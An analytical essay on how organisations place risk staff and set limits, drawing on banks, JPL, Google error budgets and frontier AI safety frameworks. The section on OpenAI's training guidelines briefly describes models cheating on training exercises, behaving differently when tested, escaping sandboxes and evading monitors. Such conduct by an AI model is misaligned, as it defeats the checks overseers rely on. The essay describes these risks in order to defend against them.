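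DORA attributes the poor results to slow approval, which leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches. It found support for this explanation in its data. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month, and each has a 2% chance of causing a fault. If the team releases them one at a time, each release has a 2% chance of failing, and the engineers know at once which change to undo. If it releases all 20 together, the release has a 33% chance of failing, and the engineers have to work out which change caused the fault. The longer search is a real drawback of large batches. But the team introduces the same number of faults either way, so part of the higher failure rate may come from counting releases instead of faults.

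The survey has a version of the cautious-bank problem too. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have a board because their software kept failing. Company size could also distort the results. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. DORA suspects heavy approval processes, but it also blames these companies' tightly connected systems, which are hard to change safely with or without a board. Finally, the survey relied on one respondent's estimates to measure a whole team's record.

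DORA recommends that another member of the team approve each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. Making the existing process clear also seems to help, since people who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. DORA's guidance *Streamlining change approval*, which still relied on the 2019 findings in June 2026, lists giving every change the same scrutiny as a mistake. DORA wants teams to flag high-risk changes for extra attention and to keep the board for decisions such as whether an earlier launch justifies the business risk.

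### Records that protect their authors

A review can take time without preventing any losses if it mainly produces a record. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations, sometimes at the expense of the risks they are supposed to deal with. Staff who fear blame want proof that they followed a process, and this paperwork can protect them after an accident without making the accident less likely.

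After Hwang's earlier fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, Credit Suisse twice reviewed whether Archegos could harm the bank's reputation. The second review, in 2018, reused some of the compliance documents from 2015, and neither review led the bank to impose any conditions. From November 2019 until the default, the two co-heads of the business received weekly reports that flagged Archegos as needing their attention, but both told the Credit Suisse investigators that they were not particularly familiar with it. According to the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's board often treated problems raised by supervisors as a compliance exercise.

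Power's argument could also explain why approval boards didn't reduce software failures. DORA observes that people far removed from a change might not understand what it will do. Such reviewers can check that the form is complete and the tests have run, but are unlikely to find a fault in the change itself.

This interpretation of how organisations behave is difficult to test, because a defensive record and a useful one can look identical. Records can also help after a loss. Investigators could reconstruct who knew what about Archegos because staff had written so much down, and the bank punished 23 people. The prospect of such an inquiry may make later managers more careful, or it may just make them write more to protect themselves. A record is more likely to prevent a loss if it names who must act and by what date, which the committee's first decision on Archegos did not do.

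### Rare losses and reversible faults

The bank studies and DORA's surveys seem to disagree about whether outside review works because they measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli looked at a bank's worst days, when it may lose money it can never recover. DORA counted faults that software teams cause all the time and can usually undo. A team can even agree on an error budget for such faults, which is the amount of failure it allows before it must stop releasing changes.

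DORA's failure rate would barely change if a risk function prevented a disaster. For example, a company might release 1,000 changes a year. About 100 of them cause small faults that cost $1,000 each to fix, and once every ten years a change causes a disaster that costs $50 million. An approval board that prevented half the disasters and none of the small faults would cut the failure rate from 10.01% to 10.005%, a difference too small for any survey of 1,000 people to detect. Yet the board would save an average of $2.5 million a year, 25 times the annual cost of all the small faults.

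The bank studies have the opposite weakness, because they would detect the cost of delays and wrong refusals only if it noticeably reduced a bank's profits or share price. If a risk officer held up a hundred sound loans for a month each, the delays would not show up in the risk management index. Banks with strong risk functions had higher profits, which suggests that such costs weren't overwhelming but doesn't show that every review justified the delay.

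AI companies make both reversible and irreversible decisions. A company can withdraw a faulty feature from its app within an hour, but once it has published a model's weights it can't get them back. DORA's findings are a good reason to let the engineers' colleagues approve the feature, but they don't support using the same process to approve the release of weights.

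## Separate, embedded or facilitating: where to put risk staff

A company that wants a stricter process for releasing a model's weights than for changing an app still has to decide who runs that process and where those people sit. Reviewers far from the work may not understand it, while those close to it may side with line managers. Kaplan and Mikes studied seven organisations whose risk functions had lasted at least five years and had top management's active support, and found several arrangements.

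Many risk departments are independent overseers that concentrate on compliance and internal controls, but none of the seven organisations limited its risk function to that role. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the risk function was a business partner with a say in line managers' decisions. Hydro One and the toymaker LEGO had independent facilitators, who ran discussions about risk and left the decisions to managers. Three banks had a dual structure, in which a central group enforced the rules while risk managers embedded in line teams advised on daily decisions. Goldman Sachs expected its risk function both to police the traders and to work closely with them, and gave its controllers, not its traders, the final say on what a position was worth.

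| Role | What risk staff may decide | Expertise they need | How they win cooperation | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent overseer | Whether the line has followed the rules | Regulation and controls | Formal authority | They criticise decisions after the event |
| Business partner | At the laboratory, new projects and the size of reserves | Enough technical knowledge to argue with the engineers | Useful criticism, and control of resources | They start to want the project as much as the line does |
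| Independent facilitator | Only what goes on the agenda | Running a discussion | Managers stay in charge | Managers hide a risk, or discuss it and do nothing |
| Dual structure | The central group enforces rules, the embedded group advises | Compliance in one group, the business in the other | Daily help, with rules behind it | Each group leaves the unpopular refusal to the other |

Kaplan and Mikes picked risk functions that already looked successful, so their cases show that these arrangements can last but not how often they fail. Their account of Goldman Sachs comes from an interview with two of its executives in February 2010.

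### Reserves at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory builds uncrewed spacecraft for NASA. In September 1999, three months before the Mars Polar Lander crashed, it lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because engineers supplied calculations in feet and pounds when NASA required metric units. Investigators found that the laboratory's risk staff had concentrated on quality checklists and overlooked such errors, which had long gone unnoticed inside separate departments. A checklist can confirm that a team did its calculation but may not show that the next team will misread it.

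The laboratory then hired Gentry Lee as chief systems engineer, in effect its chief risk officer. He described himself as a "minister without portfolio" who made sure everything worked. After listing its risks, a project team had to write a plan for each one, and Lee watched how the plans changed.

*Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes the review board that does most of the questioning. Technical experts from outside the project challenge the engineers' designs, risk estimates and plans for reducing risk. The full board meets only once or twice a year, but its head meets the project leader every quarter. Lee wanted "a culture of intellectual confrontation", and one board member, Chris Lewicki, said that they "tear each other apart". The engineers know this is coming, so they have to work out beforehand how to defend each choice.

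Risk staff at the laboratory can approve or veto a new project, and they make a final recommendation on whether to launch. Someone else makes the launch decision, but a manager who launched against the recommendation would have to justify that choice if the spacecraft failed.

The board also sets aside reserves of money and time for each part of the spacecraft, according to how new it is. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a reserve of 10% to 20% of its cost. A part that has never worked on Earth may need 50% to 75%. If a part has problems, the team can draw on the reserve without endangering the launch date.

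Reserves give engineers an incentive to be frank. When a reviewer can only approve or refuse, an engineer who admits that her new antenna may not work gives him a reason to refuse it. With reserves, the same admission can get her the means to fix it. If the antenna costs $20 million, she gets a reserve of about $3 million by calling it an extension of an old design, and about $12 million by admitting that it is new. The extra $9 million would help her fix the antenna if it fails its first test.

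But that $9 million can put the mission over budget. Suppose the mission has $200 million to cover $150 million of parts and their reserves. If $100 million of the parts are familiar and need a 15% reserve, and $50 million are new and need 60%, the total is $195 million and the mission can go ahead. Moving the antenna from the familiar group to the new one raises the total to $204 million, and the team then has to find more money, drop the antenna or wait. The laboratory has deferred and cancelled projects that couldn't cover their reserves.

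Engineers therefore benefit from being honest only while the budget has room for reserves. An engineer on a tight budget has a reason to describe a new part as an old one, while one with a generous budget might exaggerate the novelty to get spare money. The reviewers need enough expertise to recognise both. Kaplan and Mikes attribute the system's effectiveness to this expertise, which lets the reviewers challenge engineers "on their own turf". They base that judgement on a case study, not on a comparison of how many missions failed before and after 1999.

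Like the surcharge on capital in Landier and colleagues' trading model, the reserve makes the riskier choice more expensive without forbidding it. The engineers still decide which risks are worth the money. A team that cares most about its antenna can accept the risk there and use a proven engine.

Kaplan and Mikes classified the laboratory's reviewers as "independent experts" in 2012 and as business partners in 2016. Both labels fit, because the reviewers don't work on the project they judge but do know the engineering and influence the result. An organisation can therefore have reviewers who are both independent and close to the subject, as long as it employs enough experts to spare some from each project.

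### Risk officers who decide nothing

Hydro One and LEGO, by contrast, gave their risk officers almost no power. For *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) followed both companies, giving them pseudonyms, and held 69 interviews and meetings there.

Hydro One's board wanted enterprise risk management in 1999 because it was preparing to list the company on the stock exchange. It hired four consulting firms in succession. According to the company's later risk officer, each charged a quarter of a million dollars and delivered a nice report, and nothing happened. The chief executive and chief financial officer then gave the job to John Fraser, the head of internal audit. Fraser had no engineering background, and he worried that the job conflicted with his audit role, since auditors are supposed to check the risk function. He kept the records separate and wore a baseball cap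 labelled either "Internal Audit" or "ERM" to show which job he was doing.

His main tool was the workshop. Before each one, his staff drew up a list of 60 to 70 possible threats and asked the participants to choose the ten most serious. At the meeting, the participants anonymously rated each risk from 1 to 5 on how much harm it would do, how likely it was and how good the existing controls were. They discussed the results and rated the risks again until they reached a consensus. Each major risk then got an owner, so that someone would deal with faults that no single team was responsible for.

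The 1-to-5 scale let people from different departments compare their worries. Fraser's example was a 10,000-litre oil spill. Someone from finance might vote 4 because the last spill cost $10 million to clean up, while an environmental specialist might vote 3 because the damage would be local. The head of public relations might vote 3 if only the local newspaper would report it, and 4 if the oil reached a river and the national press covered it. Each learns from the others' reasons. The risk team had planned 12 workshops a year, but managers liked them so much that in one year it ran 60.

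Hydro One also linked the ratings to money. Engineers who wanted funds for a project had to estimate how much risk it would remove per dollar, which they called "bang for the buck". Suppose replacing a transformer would remove 3 points of risk for $6 million, and clearing trees from a power line would remove 2 points for $2 million. The trees come first because clearing them removes 1 point per million dollars, while replacing the transformer removes half a point. As at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a manager who hides a risk loses the chance to get money to deal with it. She might exaggerate the risk instead, but she has to defend her figures in front of colleagues who want the same money, and technical experts check them.

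LEGO's risk officer was a financial controller who initially turned the job down because he didn't want to spend the rest of his career on compliance. At first, managers threw his team out for talking in jargon. In 2009 he asked senior managers to discuss four scenarios based on trends identified by the World Economic Forum, but his report on the discussions ended up "in the bottom of everybody's drawer". He concluded that the managers had no stake in scenarios somebody else had written, so he let them write their own. He also added an hour at the end of each session in which they had to agree who would do what, and by when. In 2013 the company held 23 sessions covering 21 business plans, and managers identified 136 issues that needed action.

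His team refused to give advice during the sessions. "Even if you know the solution, keep your mouth shut," one of its members told Mikes. The risk officer explained that if he corrected the managers, he would begin to own their risks.

The risk officer had some power because he wrote a report for the board twice a year. When one manager was late with an update, the risk officer mentioned that the board might conclude the manager wasn't in control of the problem. The manager spent three hours of his Christmas holiday filling in the forms. The report also had a section for the risk team's own opinions, where the risk officer once warned that the company might miss its target of 11% sales growth. The chief financial officer disagreed but let the warning go to the board.

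His work also went beyond preventing risks. His simulations suggested that LEGO was taking too little risk, and he told every manager who would listen. The company went on to beat its 2013 sales targets, though he declined to take credit.

Both companies later moved the risk officer further down the hierarchy, and Mikes found that neither officer lost influence. She concludes that calls to spend more on risk management and promote risk officers may be misguided. By contrast, Aebi and colleagues found that banks did better in the financial crisis if their risk officer reported to the board. One possible reason for the difference is that a bank's risk officer may need to stop a deal immediately, whereas Fraser needed a few hundred managers to tell one another what worried them.

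Facilitation depends on managers saying what they know. Hydro One introduced a new customer information system in May 2013, and by June more than 89,000 customers had not received bills, according to a fact sheet from the Ontario Ombudsman. That November, executives told the board that complaints had quadrupled but reported customer satisfaction of 80%. Global News' *Ontario ombudsman releases report into Hydro One billing practices* reports that the ombudsman later accused the company of lying to its board. There is no sign that the risk staff were at fault. But if the ombudsman is right, Hydro One misled its directors about a serious risk despite having a widely admired system for discussing risk, and a risk officer with no authority to make decisions could not have delayed the launch of the customer information system.

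### How two British banks' risk managers gained influence

In *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), Hall, Mikes and Millo studied two British banks for five years to find out how risk managers avoid being irrelevant. The risk officer at one of them, a retail bank given the pseudonym Saxon Bank, had inherited a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant".

The risk managers at Saxon and at the other bank, Anglo, had equal influence in theory, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank while Anglo's were hardly visible outside their own field. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo attribute the difference to four skills, which they call trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four and Anglo's in only some.

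Toolmaking means adopting, using and reworking tools. During the financial crisis, Saxon's risk managers enlisted the bank's economists to build scenarios of how bad things might get. Managers also discussed risks face to face in quarterly performance reviews, and individuals were accountable for how they would respond.

A tool might influence a team more than a memo would. Suppose a risk manager thinks a lending team is too exposed to unemployment. He could say so in a memo, but the team might file it and do nothing. If he gives them a spreadsheet that turns any unemployment rate into expected losses, they may use it to set their own targets. They would then consider his concern while they are still making the plan, and they could change the assumptions to see what happens. But a mistake in the spreadsheet will affect everyone who relies on it.

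Two banks are too few to show that tools made the difference, since Saxon may also have had a more persuasive risk officer or a more receptive chief executive. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes's study of the risk functions of 15 large international banks, suggests that risk officers can gain influence in more than one way. Eight chief risk officers were heavily involved in strategy, including one who played a pivotal part in a decision to enter the Chinese market. Four of the eight relied on advanced risk models, and the other four relied mainly on long experience of what could go wrong.

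Mikes did this research between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the crisis, so it shows who had the board's attention but not whether their influence prevented losses.

A risk department can lose influence by extending its measurements. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied two banks in detail and drew on 53 further interviews at five others. Risk staff who applied their models to more kinds of risk were better at establishing themselves as a separate group of experts, but they had little ability or desire to contribute when executives discussed strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Other risk staff relied less on models and more on judgement, and deliberately kept their boundary with the business blurred. They had less mystique as experts but found it easier to get things done.

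### Embedded staff and the "1.5 line"

JP Morgan's private bank, which invests for wealthy clients, began embedding risk managers in the business in 2007. They reported both to line executives and to a central risk function. One of the risk managers, Gregoriy Zhikarev, told Kaplan and Mikes that a portfolio manager might bring him three trades that, according to the risk model, all added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, the manager would say that this wasn't what he wanted, and they would redesign the trades together.

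Zhikarev saw the trades before the portfolio manager committed himself to them, so nobody had to refuse anything. The same arrangement would have helped the team with the invoice-paying agent. A risk specialist on that team could have asked about new payees in the first week, before the engineers built a product that needed two more weeks of changes.

The usual objection to embedding risk managers is that they "go native". They eat lunch with the traders, share their deadlines and may hope for a job on the trading side, and in time they help to make deals instead of questioning them. Kaplan and Mikes call this the chief danger of embedding and hold the senior risk officer and the chief executive responsible for preventing it.

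An embedded risk manager can be more useful than a distant reviewer, even if loyalty to his colleagues sometimes keeps him quiet. Suppose a bank's traders propose 100 dangerous trades. The embedded manager notices 80 but speaks up about only half of those, so he stops 40. A reviewer at headquarters speaks up about every dangerous trade he notices, but he notices only 30. The reviewer would stop more trades only if the embedded manager kept quiet about more than 50 of the 80.

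But these totals don't account for how dangerous each trade is, and an insider's loyalty may be strongest when the deal is largest. If the insider speaks up about 40 small trades but not the one that could ruin the bank, the bank would be better off with the outsider, as long as that trade is among the 30 the outsider notices.

The dual structure is meant to provide both kinds of protection. If the central reviewer catches 30% of the 60 trades the insider let through, together they stop 58. This works only if the central reviewer has his own information. If he relies on the insider's reports, the total stays at 40, even though the bank is paying for two reviewers.

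Credit Suisse had both embedded and separate risk staff, and neither group prevented the bank's losses on Archegos. A separate group is a weak safeguard if the embedded staff control what information it gets, or if both groups are afraid of losing the same client.

The two jobs also conflict. Mikes points out that risk staff who rely too heavily on regulations may lose credibility as advisers, while those who concentrate on advice may become less effective at enforcing the rules. Dividing the jobs between two groups reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A trader will tell an embedded risk manager less if she expects him to pass everything to the central group, but if he passes on nothing, the central group can't do its job. One compromise is to agree beforehand what he must report, such as a breach of a limit, and let him keep her early ideas confidential.

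Banks now argue about a version of this called the "1.5 line": risk and control staff who sit between the business and the independent risk function. *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some banks say this arrangement helps them respond to risk faster, but that supervisors are divided over it.

Both sides can be right, because the effect depends on whether the bank keeps its second line intact. A bank that adds specialists to the business and keeps a full central department gains speed without giving up its outside check, though it has to pay for both. If it moves people out of the central department to create the 1.5 line, it may get faster answers from staff whose bonuses the business now influences. An organisation chart could show the same number of risk staff in both cases, so a supervisor would learn more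 by asking who sets the embedded staff's pay, who can dismiss them and whether the central department can see the trades without their help.

### Which role suits which work

In *Towards a Contingency Theory of Enterprise Risk Management* (2014), Mikes and Kaplan draw on more than 250 interviews to argue that the right design for risk management depends partly on the type of risk. They offer this as a theory for other researchers to test. If correct, it would explain why studies of enterprise risk management have reached inconsistent results, since a design that helps a bank might do nothing for a toymaker.

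In their cases, where risk staff should sit depends most clearly on how fast the risks change. A space project's risks are mostly known by the end of its first meeting, because the laws of physics won't change before the launch, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory can hold formal reviews once or twice a year. Hydro One's risks shift with demand, regulation and the age of its equipment, so Fraser ran workshops all year. At an investment bank, risks can change from one trade to the next. If reviews are six months apart, a risk that appears at a random moment goes unreviewed for three months on average. That is far too long for a trading desk, so fast-changing work favours embedded staff.

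The expertise that risk staff need depends on where the danger comes from. If the main danger is a technical fault, the reviewer has to understand the technology well enough to notice when a confident engineer is wrong, and skill at running workshops isn't enough. When the danger comes from many small decisions across a company, nobody is expert in all of it. A facilitator can then be more useful than a specialist, because the people in the workshop already have the knowledge between them.

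The size of the worst possible loss should determine who makes the final decision. Embedded advisers and facilitators can both fail without obvious signs, which is tolerable if the company can recover and learn from the failure. Before a step that could cause a ruinous or irreversible loss, such as launching a spacecraft, somebody outside the team should at least make a formal recommendation. Hydro One is a partial exception. A failure of its network can kill people, yet its risk officer made none of the decisions. However, the company also had technical experts who challenged its engineers' plans.

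Teams that build AI models have reasons to use both embedded and separate risk staff. Their work changes quickly, and a reviewer needs to know a lot about training to question it, which favours placing safety researchers inside the team. If the team changes its model every week and a central group reviews it every quarter, a new danger goes unreviewed for six or seven weeks on average. But the worst losses could be very large and irreversible, which favours a separate group with authority over the largest decisions.

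The dual structure therefore looks like the best fit for AI companies, though this is an inference from banks and spacecraft. Researchers embedded in the team would help choose the training data, tests and safeguards while these are still easy to change. A central group would judge the few steps that are hard to reverse. To avoid Credit Suisse's problem, it would need to run its own tests on the model instead of relying on the team's summary. It should also set the embedded researchers' pay and decide their promotions, so that their careers don't depend on the team they question.

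An AI company could copy the laboratory's reserves too. A team with ten weeks of work ahead might set aside a week and a half for a model much like the last one, and six weeks for one with an untested ability, with computing power reserved in the same proportions. If a researcher reported a worrying result, the team could then use the reserved time rather than delay the launch. The percentages would be harder to choose than for a spacecraft, because the laboratory has decades of experience with parts that fail, while an AI company may not know what kind of failure to expect. A team under pressure from a rival would also be tempted to call every model a simple extension of the last.

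Moving researchers between teams would make them less likely to adopt a team's outlook, but they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful. If a researcher needs three months to learn a team's systems and moves every year, she spends a quarter of her time learning them. If she moves every three years, she spends only a twelfth, but she has much longer to grow attached to the model she is supposed to question.

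## Limits, budgets and pay rules agreed before a dispute

Wherever risk staff sit in the organization, they will have fewer disputes with line staff if both sides agree on a rule before they know which project it will stop. They can then argue about a measurement instead of a colleague's judgement. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's reserves work partly this way, because an engineer knows how much reserve money an untested part requires before she proposes one. In Landier and colleagues' trading model, the capital charge that rises with bad news also works this way.

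A fair rule is also easier to agree on early. The invoice-paying agent in the first section paid 30 of 2,000 forged invoices, or three in 200. A head of product with no launch pending might accept that a person must confirm payments by any agent that pays more than one in 200 forged invoices. After ten weeks of work, she would have a reason to argue for a limit of four in 200.

### Google's error budget

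Google's software teams use a limit of this kind, called an error budget. According to a Google talk in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives (Google)*, product managers and the engineers responsible for reliability first agree on how much of the time a service should work. If they choose 99.9%, the service may fail for 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. A team can also count failed requests. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may fail 0.1% of them, or 1,000.

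Monitoring software tracks how much of the budget the team has used. Under Thurgood's policy, written for an example game service, the team keeps releasing changes as long as the service has met its target over the previous four weeks. Once the team has exceeded its budget, it stops all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so stopping releases removes the main source of new failures.

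During the freeze, the team must work on reliability if its own bug used up the budget, but it may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network fault. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, which here means an outage of about nine minutes, the team must investigate and give at least one repair top priority.

The length of a freeze depends on the period over which the company counts downtime. If the budget resets each month, a team that exceeds it on day 1 can release nothing for the rest of the month, while one that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to stop at all. Google Cloud (2018) considers this a poor way to serve customers, who don't care which day of the month an outage falls on. The alternative is to count downtime over the last 30 days. If a service fails for 20 minutes on the 1st and 30 minutes on the 20th, the team has exceeded its 43.2-minute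 budget by 6.8 minutes. It has to wait about 11 days, until the first outage is more than 30 days old, before it can release again.

Developers accept this because the rule restrains reviewers too. Nobody can hold up a release just because it feels risky while some of the budget remains. In *Engineering Error Budgets*, the software company GitLab, which also uses the method, quotes Google's description of the budget as a "clear, objective metric".

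The budget also gives developers their own reason to want safer releases. Suppose a team makes 20 releases a month, each with a 5% chance of causing a 40-minute outage. It averages 40 minutes of downtime a month, so it can't release much more often without exceeding the budget. If the engineers learn to undo a bad release in 20 minutes, they can make 40 releases a month with the same average downtime.

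Thurgood states that his policy is "not intended to serve as a punishment", and describes a freeze as permission to concentrate on reliability. Disputes are still possible, because a team can avoid reliability work by blaming the network. The chief technology officer settles them by deciding whether the count is right and what the policy requires, which is a narrower question than whether a release is a good idea. Thurgood's document is a template, so it doesn't show how often executives give way.

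### When failures are rare or permanent

An error budget suits frequent failures that software can count and engineers can undo. Severe AI risks have none of these properties. A company that accepts a 1% chance of a disaster each year would need about 300 years without one to be confident that it was within its limit. By comparison, the game service gets a million observations every four weeks.

Stopping after the limit has been passed doesn't help much either. Forty minutes of failure drop out of the count after a month, and the players come back. But if a company publishes a model's weights and criminals use them to attack hospitals, a release freeze won't recover the weights. The company may not even know about the attacks, since the criminals run the model on their own computers.

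Other industries do set limits on events too rare to count. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American aviation regulator, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single plane would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates, so that they can act before anything has gone wrong.

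### Pairing a danger signal with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues adapt this method to AI. The company first states its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses measures of danger, such as a model's score on a test, and of protection, such as how hard the model is to steal. When the danger measure reaches a set level, the protection measure must reach a matching one. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must be protected at the third level on a scale of security against theft. The pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

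The company sets the numbers in such a rule by working through how the harm would happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group could do $500 million of damage only if it first stole the company's model. Experts estimate how likely the group would be to succeed once it had the model. The company divides its 1% tolerance for that damage by their estimate to get the highest chance of theft it can accept.

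| Score on the hacking tasks | Yearly chance of a $500m attack if criminals have the model | Highest acceptable yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 2% | 50% |
| 60% to 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Above 75% | 25% | 4% |

If ordinary security leaves a 30% chance of theft, the company can build a model that scores 50% but not one that scores 65%. Stronger security that cuts the chance to 8% would allow the model that scores 65%, because 8% of 10% is 0.8%. Neither level of security is enough for a model that scores 80%, so the framework would require the company to pause development until it could protect that model better.

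Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and protection determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the worst AI risks, so in practice companies have to control capability. They also compare the tolerance to a budget that a company can divide between dangers. If this company allotted half of its 1% to another kind of attack, every figure in the last column would halve. Unlike Google's budget, this one consists of estimated risk, so the company can use up all of it without any harm occurring.

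The method can also reduce some of the delay that builders complain about. A company can estimate the risks, set the thresholds and forecast a model's scores before the final training run begins, leaving only the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers for later. Suppose stronger security takes 20 weeks to build and training takes 16. A company that starts the security work only after the finished model scores 65% is delayed by 20 weeks, but one that forecasts the score can start four weeks before training and have the security ready when training ends.

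The weak point is the link between a test score and real damage, which Campos and colleagues concede is still difficult to quantify. They suggest surveying experts on questions such as which task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang became much more likely to get malicious software into a large American company. If the true chance in the second row were 30% instead of 10%, the company with strong security would face a 2.4% risk even though it had followed its rule exactly.

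A score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model might complete 57% of the tasks at the first attempt and 66% with better tools and more computing time. Staff who want to stay below the 60% threshold could stop testing early, without falsifying anything. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to put in as much effort as a real attacker would, and want independent outsiders to examine the test methods.

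### Making the line prove its case

A threshold doesn't determine what to do if the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a company builds 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Its tests identify 56 as safe and 4 as dangerous but are inconclusive for the other 40, which include 6 dangerous ones. If the company stops only the models it has shown to be dangerous, it releases those 6. Requiring every model to be shown safe before release would stop all 6, but also 34 safe ones.

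A safety case follows the second approach. The people who want to proceed have to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the technique to safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill people or cause serious property damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested borrowing it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, both for companies' own decisions and for government regulation.

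OpenAI began to apply the idea to training in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

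The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), describes three layers of protection that the documentation should cover:

- Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave. Staff and software check the training data, repair exercises in which the model could earn a high score by cheating, and look for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
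- Containment should stop a misbehaving model from getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. OpenAI wants staff to keep attacking the sandbox to find its weaknesses.
- Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour in time for staff to respond.

How strong the argument is depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model attempts something harmful, a 5% chance that the sandbox fails to contain it and a 20% chance that the monitors miss it. If these are independent, the chance that all three happen is 0.1%. But if any fault that lets the model out of the sandbox also stops the monitors from detecting it, the chance is 0.5%.

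OpenAI's guidelines require another member of staff to look for such gaps and write a dissent report, which sets out possible flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. Colleagues may take this criticism less personally because the process requires it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, any one of whom can veto the run.

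The vetoes rely on three people's discretion rather than a rule agreed in advance. If each person independently stopped one sound run in ten, together they would stop about 27% of sound runs. They might instead stop very few, since they all read the same document and at least one manages research. OpenAI therefore needs to track the vetoes' effects as well as who holds them.

The automatic pause is closer to an error budget. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, training stops, and no junior employee has to persuade an executive to stop it. But the rule checks only whether somebody acknowledged the alert. Monitors that catch nearly all misbehaviour will probably also raise many false alarms, and tired staff could learn to acknowledge alerts without investigating them.

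The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if staff discover a security hole that undermines a safety case. They call for investigating the causes of serious incidents and publishing the findings. According to Bu, OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

### Bonuses the company can withhold or take back

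Pay rules can also settle a dispute in advance by setting what the people who launch a product will lose if it fails. A company can defer a bonus for years and cancel it if the work turns out badly. With a clawback, the company takes back money it has already paid.

Suppose a project lead earns a $100,000 bonus for a launch. If the company pays her at once, she keeps the money even if the launch later fails. If it defers the bonus for three years and cancels it after a serious failure, a launch with a 30% chance of failure is worth an expected $70,000 to her. She would then prefer a slower, much safer version that earned her $80,000. But if her only alternative is to launch nothing, she still has a financial reason to launch with a 90% chance of failure, because her expected bonus is $10,000.

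Deferring one bonus therefore takes away her reward for failure without giving her anything to lose. She does have something to lose if the company can also cancel bonuses from earlier years. If $500,000 of those bonuses is at stake, she gains by launching only if the chance of failure is below one in six. A clawback of earlier pay has the same effect in principle, but the company has to recover the money from people who may have spent it or left.

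Failures also have to come to light before the bonus is paid. If half of them appear only afterward, an employee will discount the risk by half. And if she notices a problem in the third year, she has a reason to say nothing until she is paid. This matters more for a model that helps somebody plan an attack than for a faulty app, because the attack may come years later and investigators may never trace it to the model.

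Credit Suisse's experience suggests that clawback can't repair much damage. After Archegos, the bank recovered roughly $70 million in pay, little more than 1% of its $5.5 billion loss. The benefit of clawback therefore has to come from making people careful beforehand, and it evidently didn't make them careful enough at Credit Suisse. But one bank's failure doesn't show how many losses the threat of clawback prevents elsewhere, and Silicon Valley Bank, where executives' pay didn't depend on risk at all, also failed.

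The usual advice is to keep reviewers' pay separate from the results they review. The project lead shouldn't set it, and it shouldn't rise when a product launches. It can still be generous. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher profits during the financial crisis at banks with relatively well-paid risk officers, though a bank's general caution could explain both the pay and the profits.

Separation also has a drawback. In Kishore's model, a reviewer on a fixed wage who fears for his reputation always recommends the safe project. A company could instead reward him for accuracy, measured by rechecking a sample of his approvals and refusals a year later. The approvals would teach it more, since refused projects usually leave no result to check, but it could run small, contained trials of a few of the refused ones.

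OpenAI's guidelines instead make the senior leader in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in that leader's performance reviews. The effect on behaviour will depend on how much they count. If safety made up a tenth of a review, a successful run could easily outweigh a poor safety case.

### How agreed limits come undone

Even an exact limit can fail if people can change it, or how it is measured, when somebody important wants to cross it. Credit Suisse had dollar limits on Archegos, but its credit risk department agreed to use a milder test and later raised the limits. Silicon Valley Bank's managers stayed within their limits by changing their assumptions.

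AI companies' limits are usually less exact. Most appear in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve such policies and notes that companies may update them as they learn more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets its thresholds at levels of ability associated with "meaningful increases in risk of severe harm". People could honestly disagree about whether an increase is meaningful, and a launch date will influence the decision.

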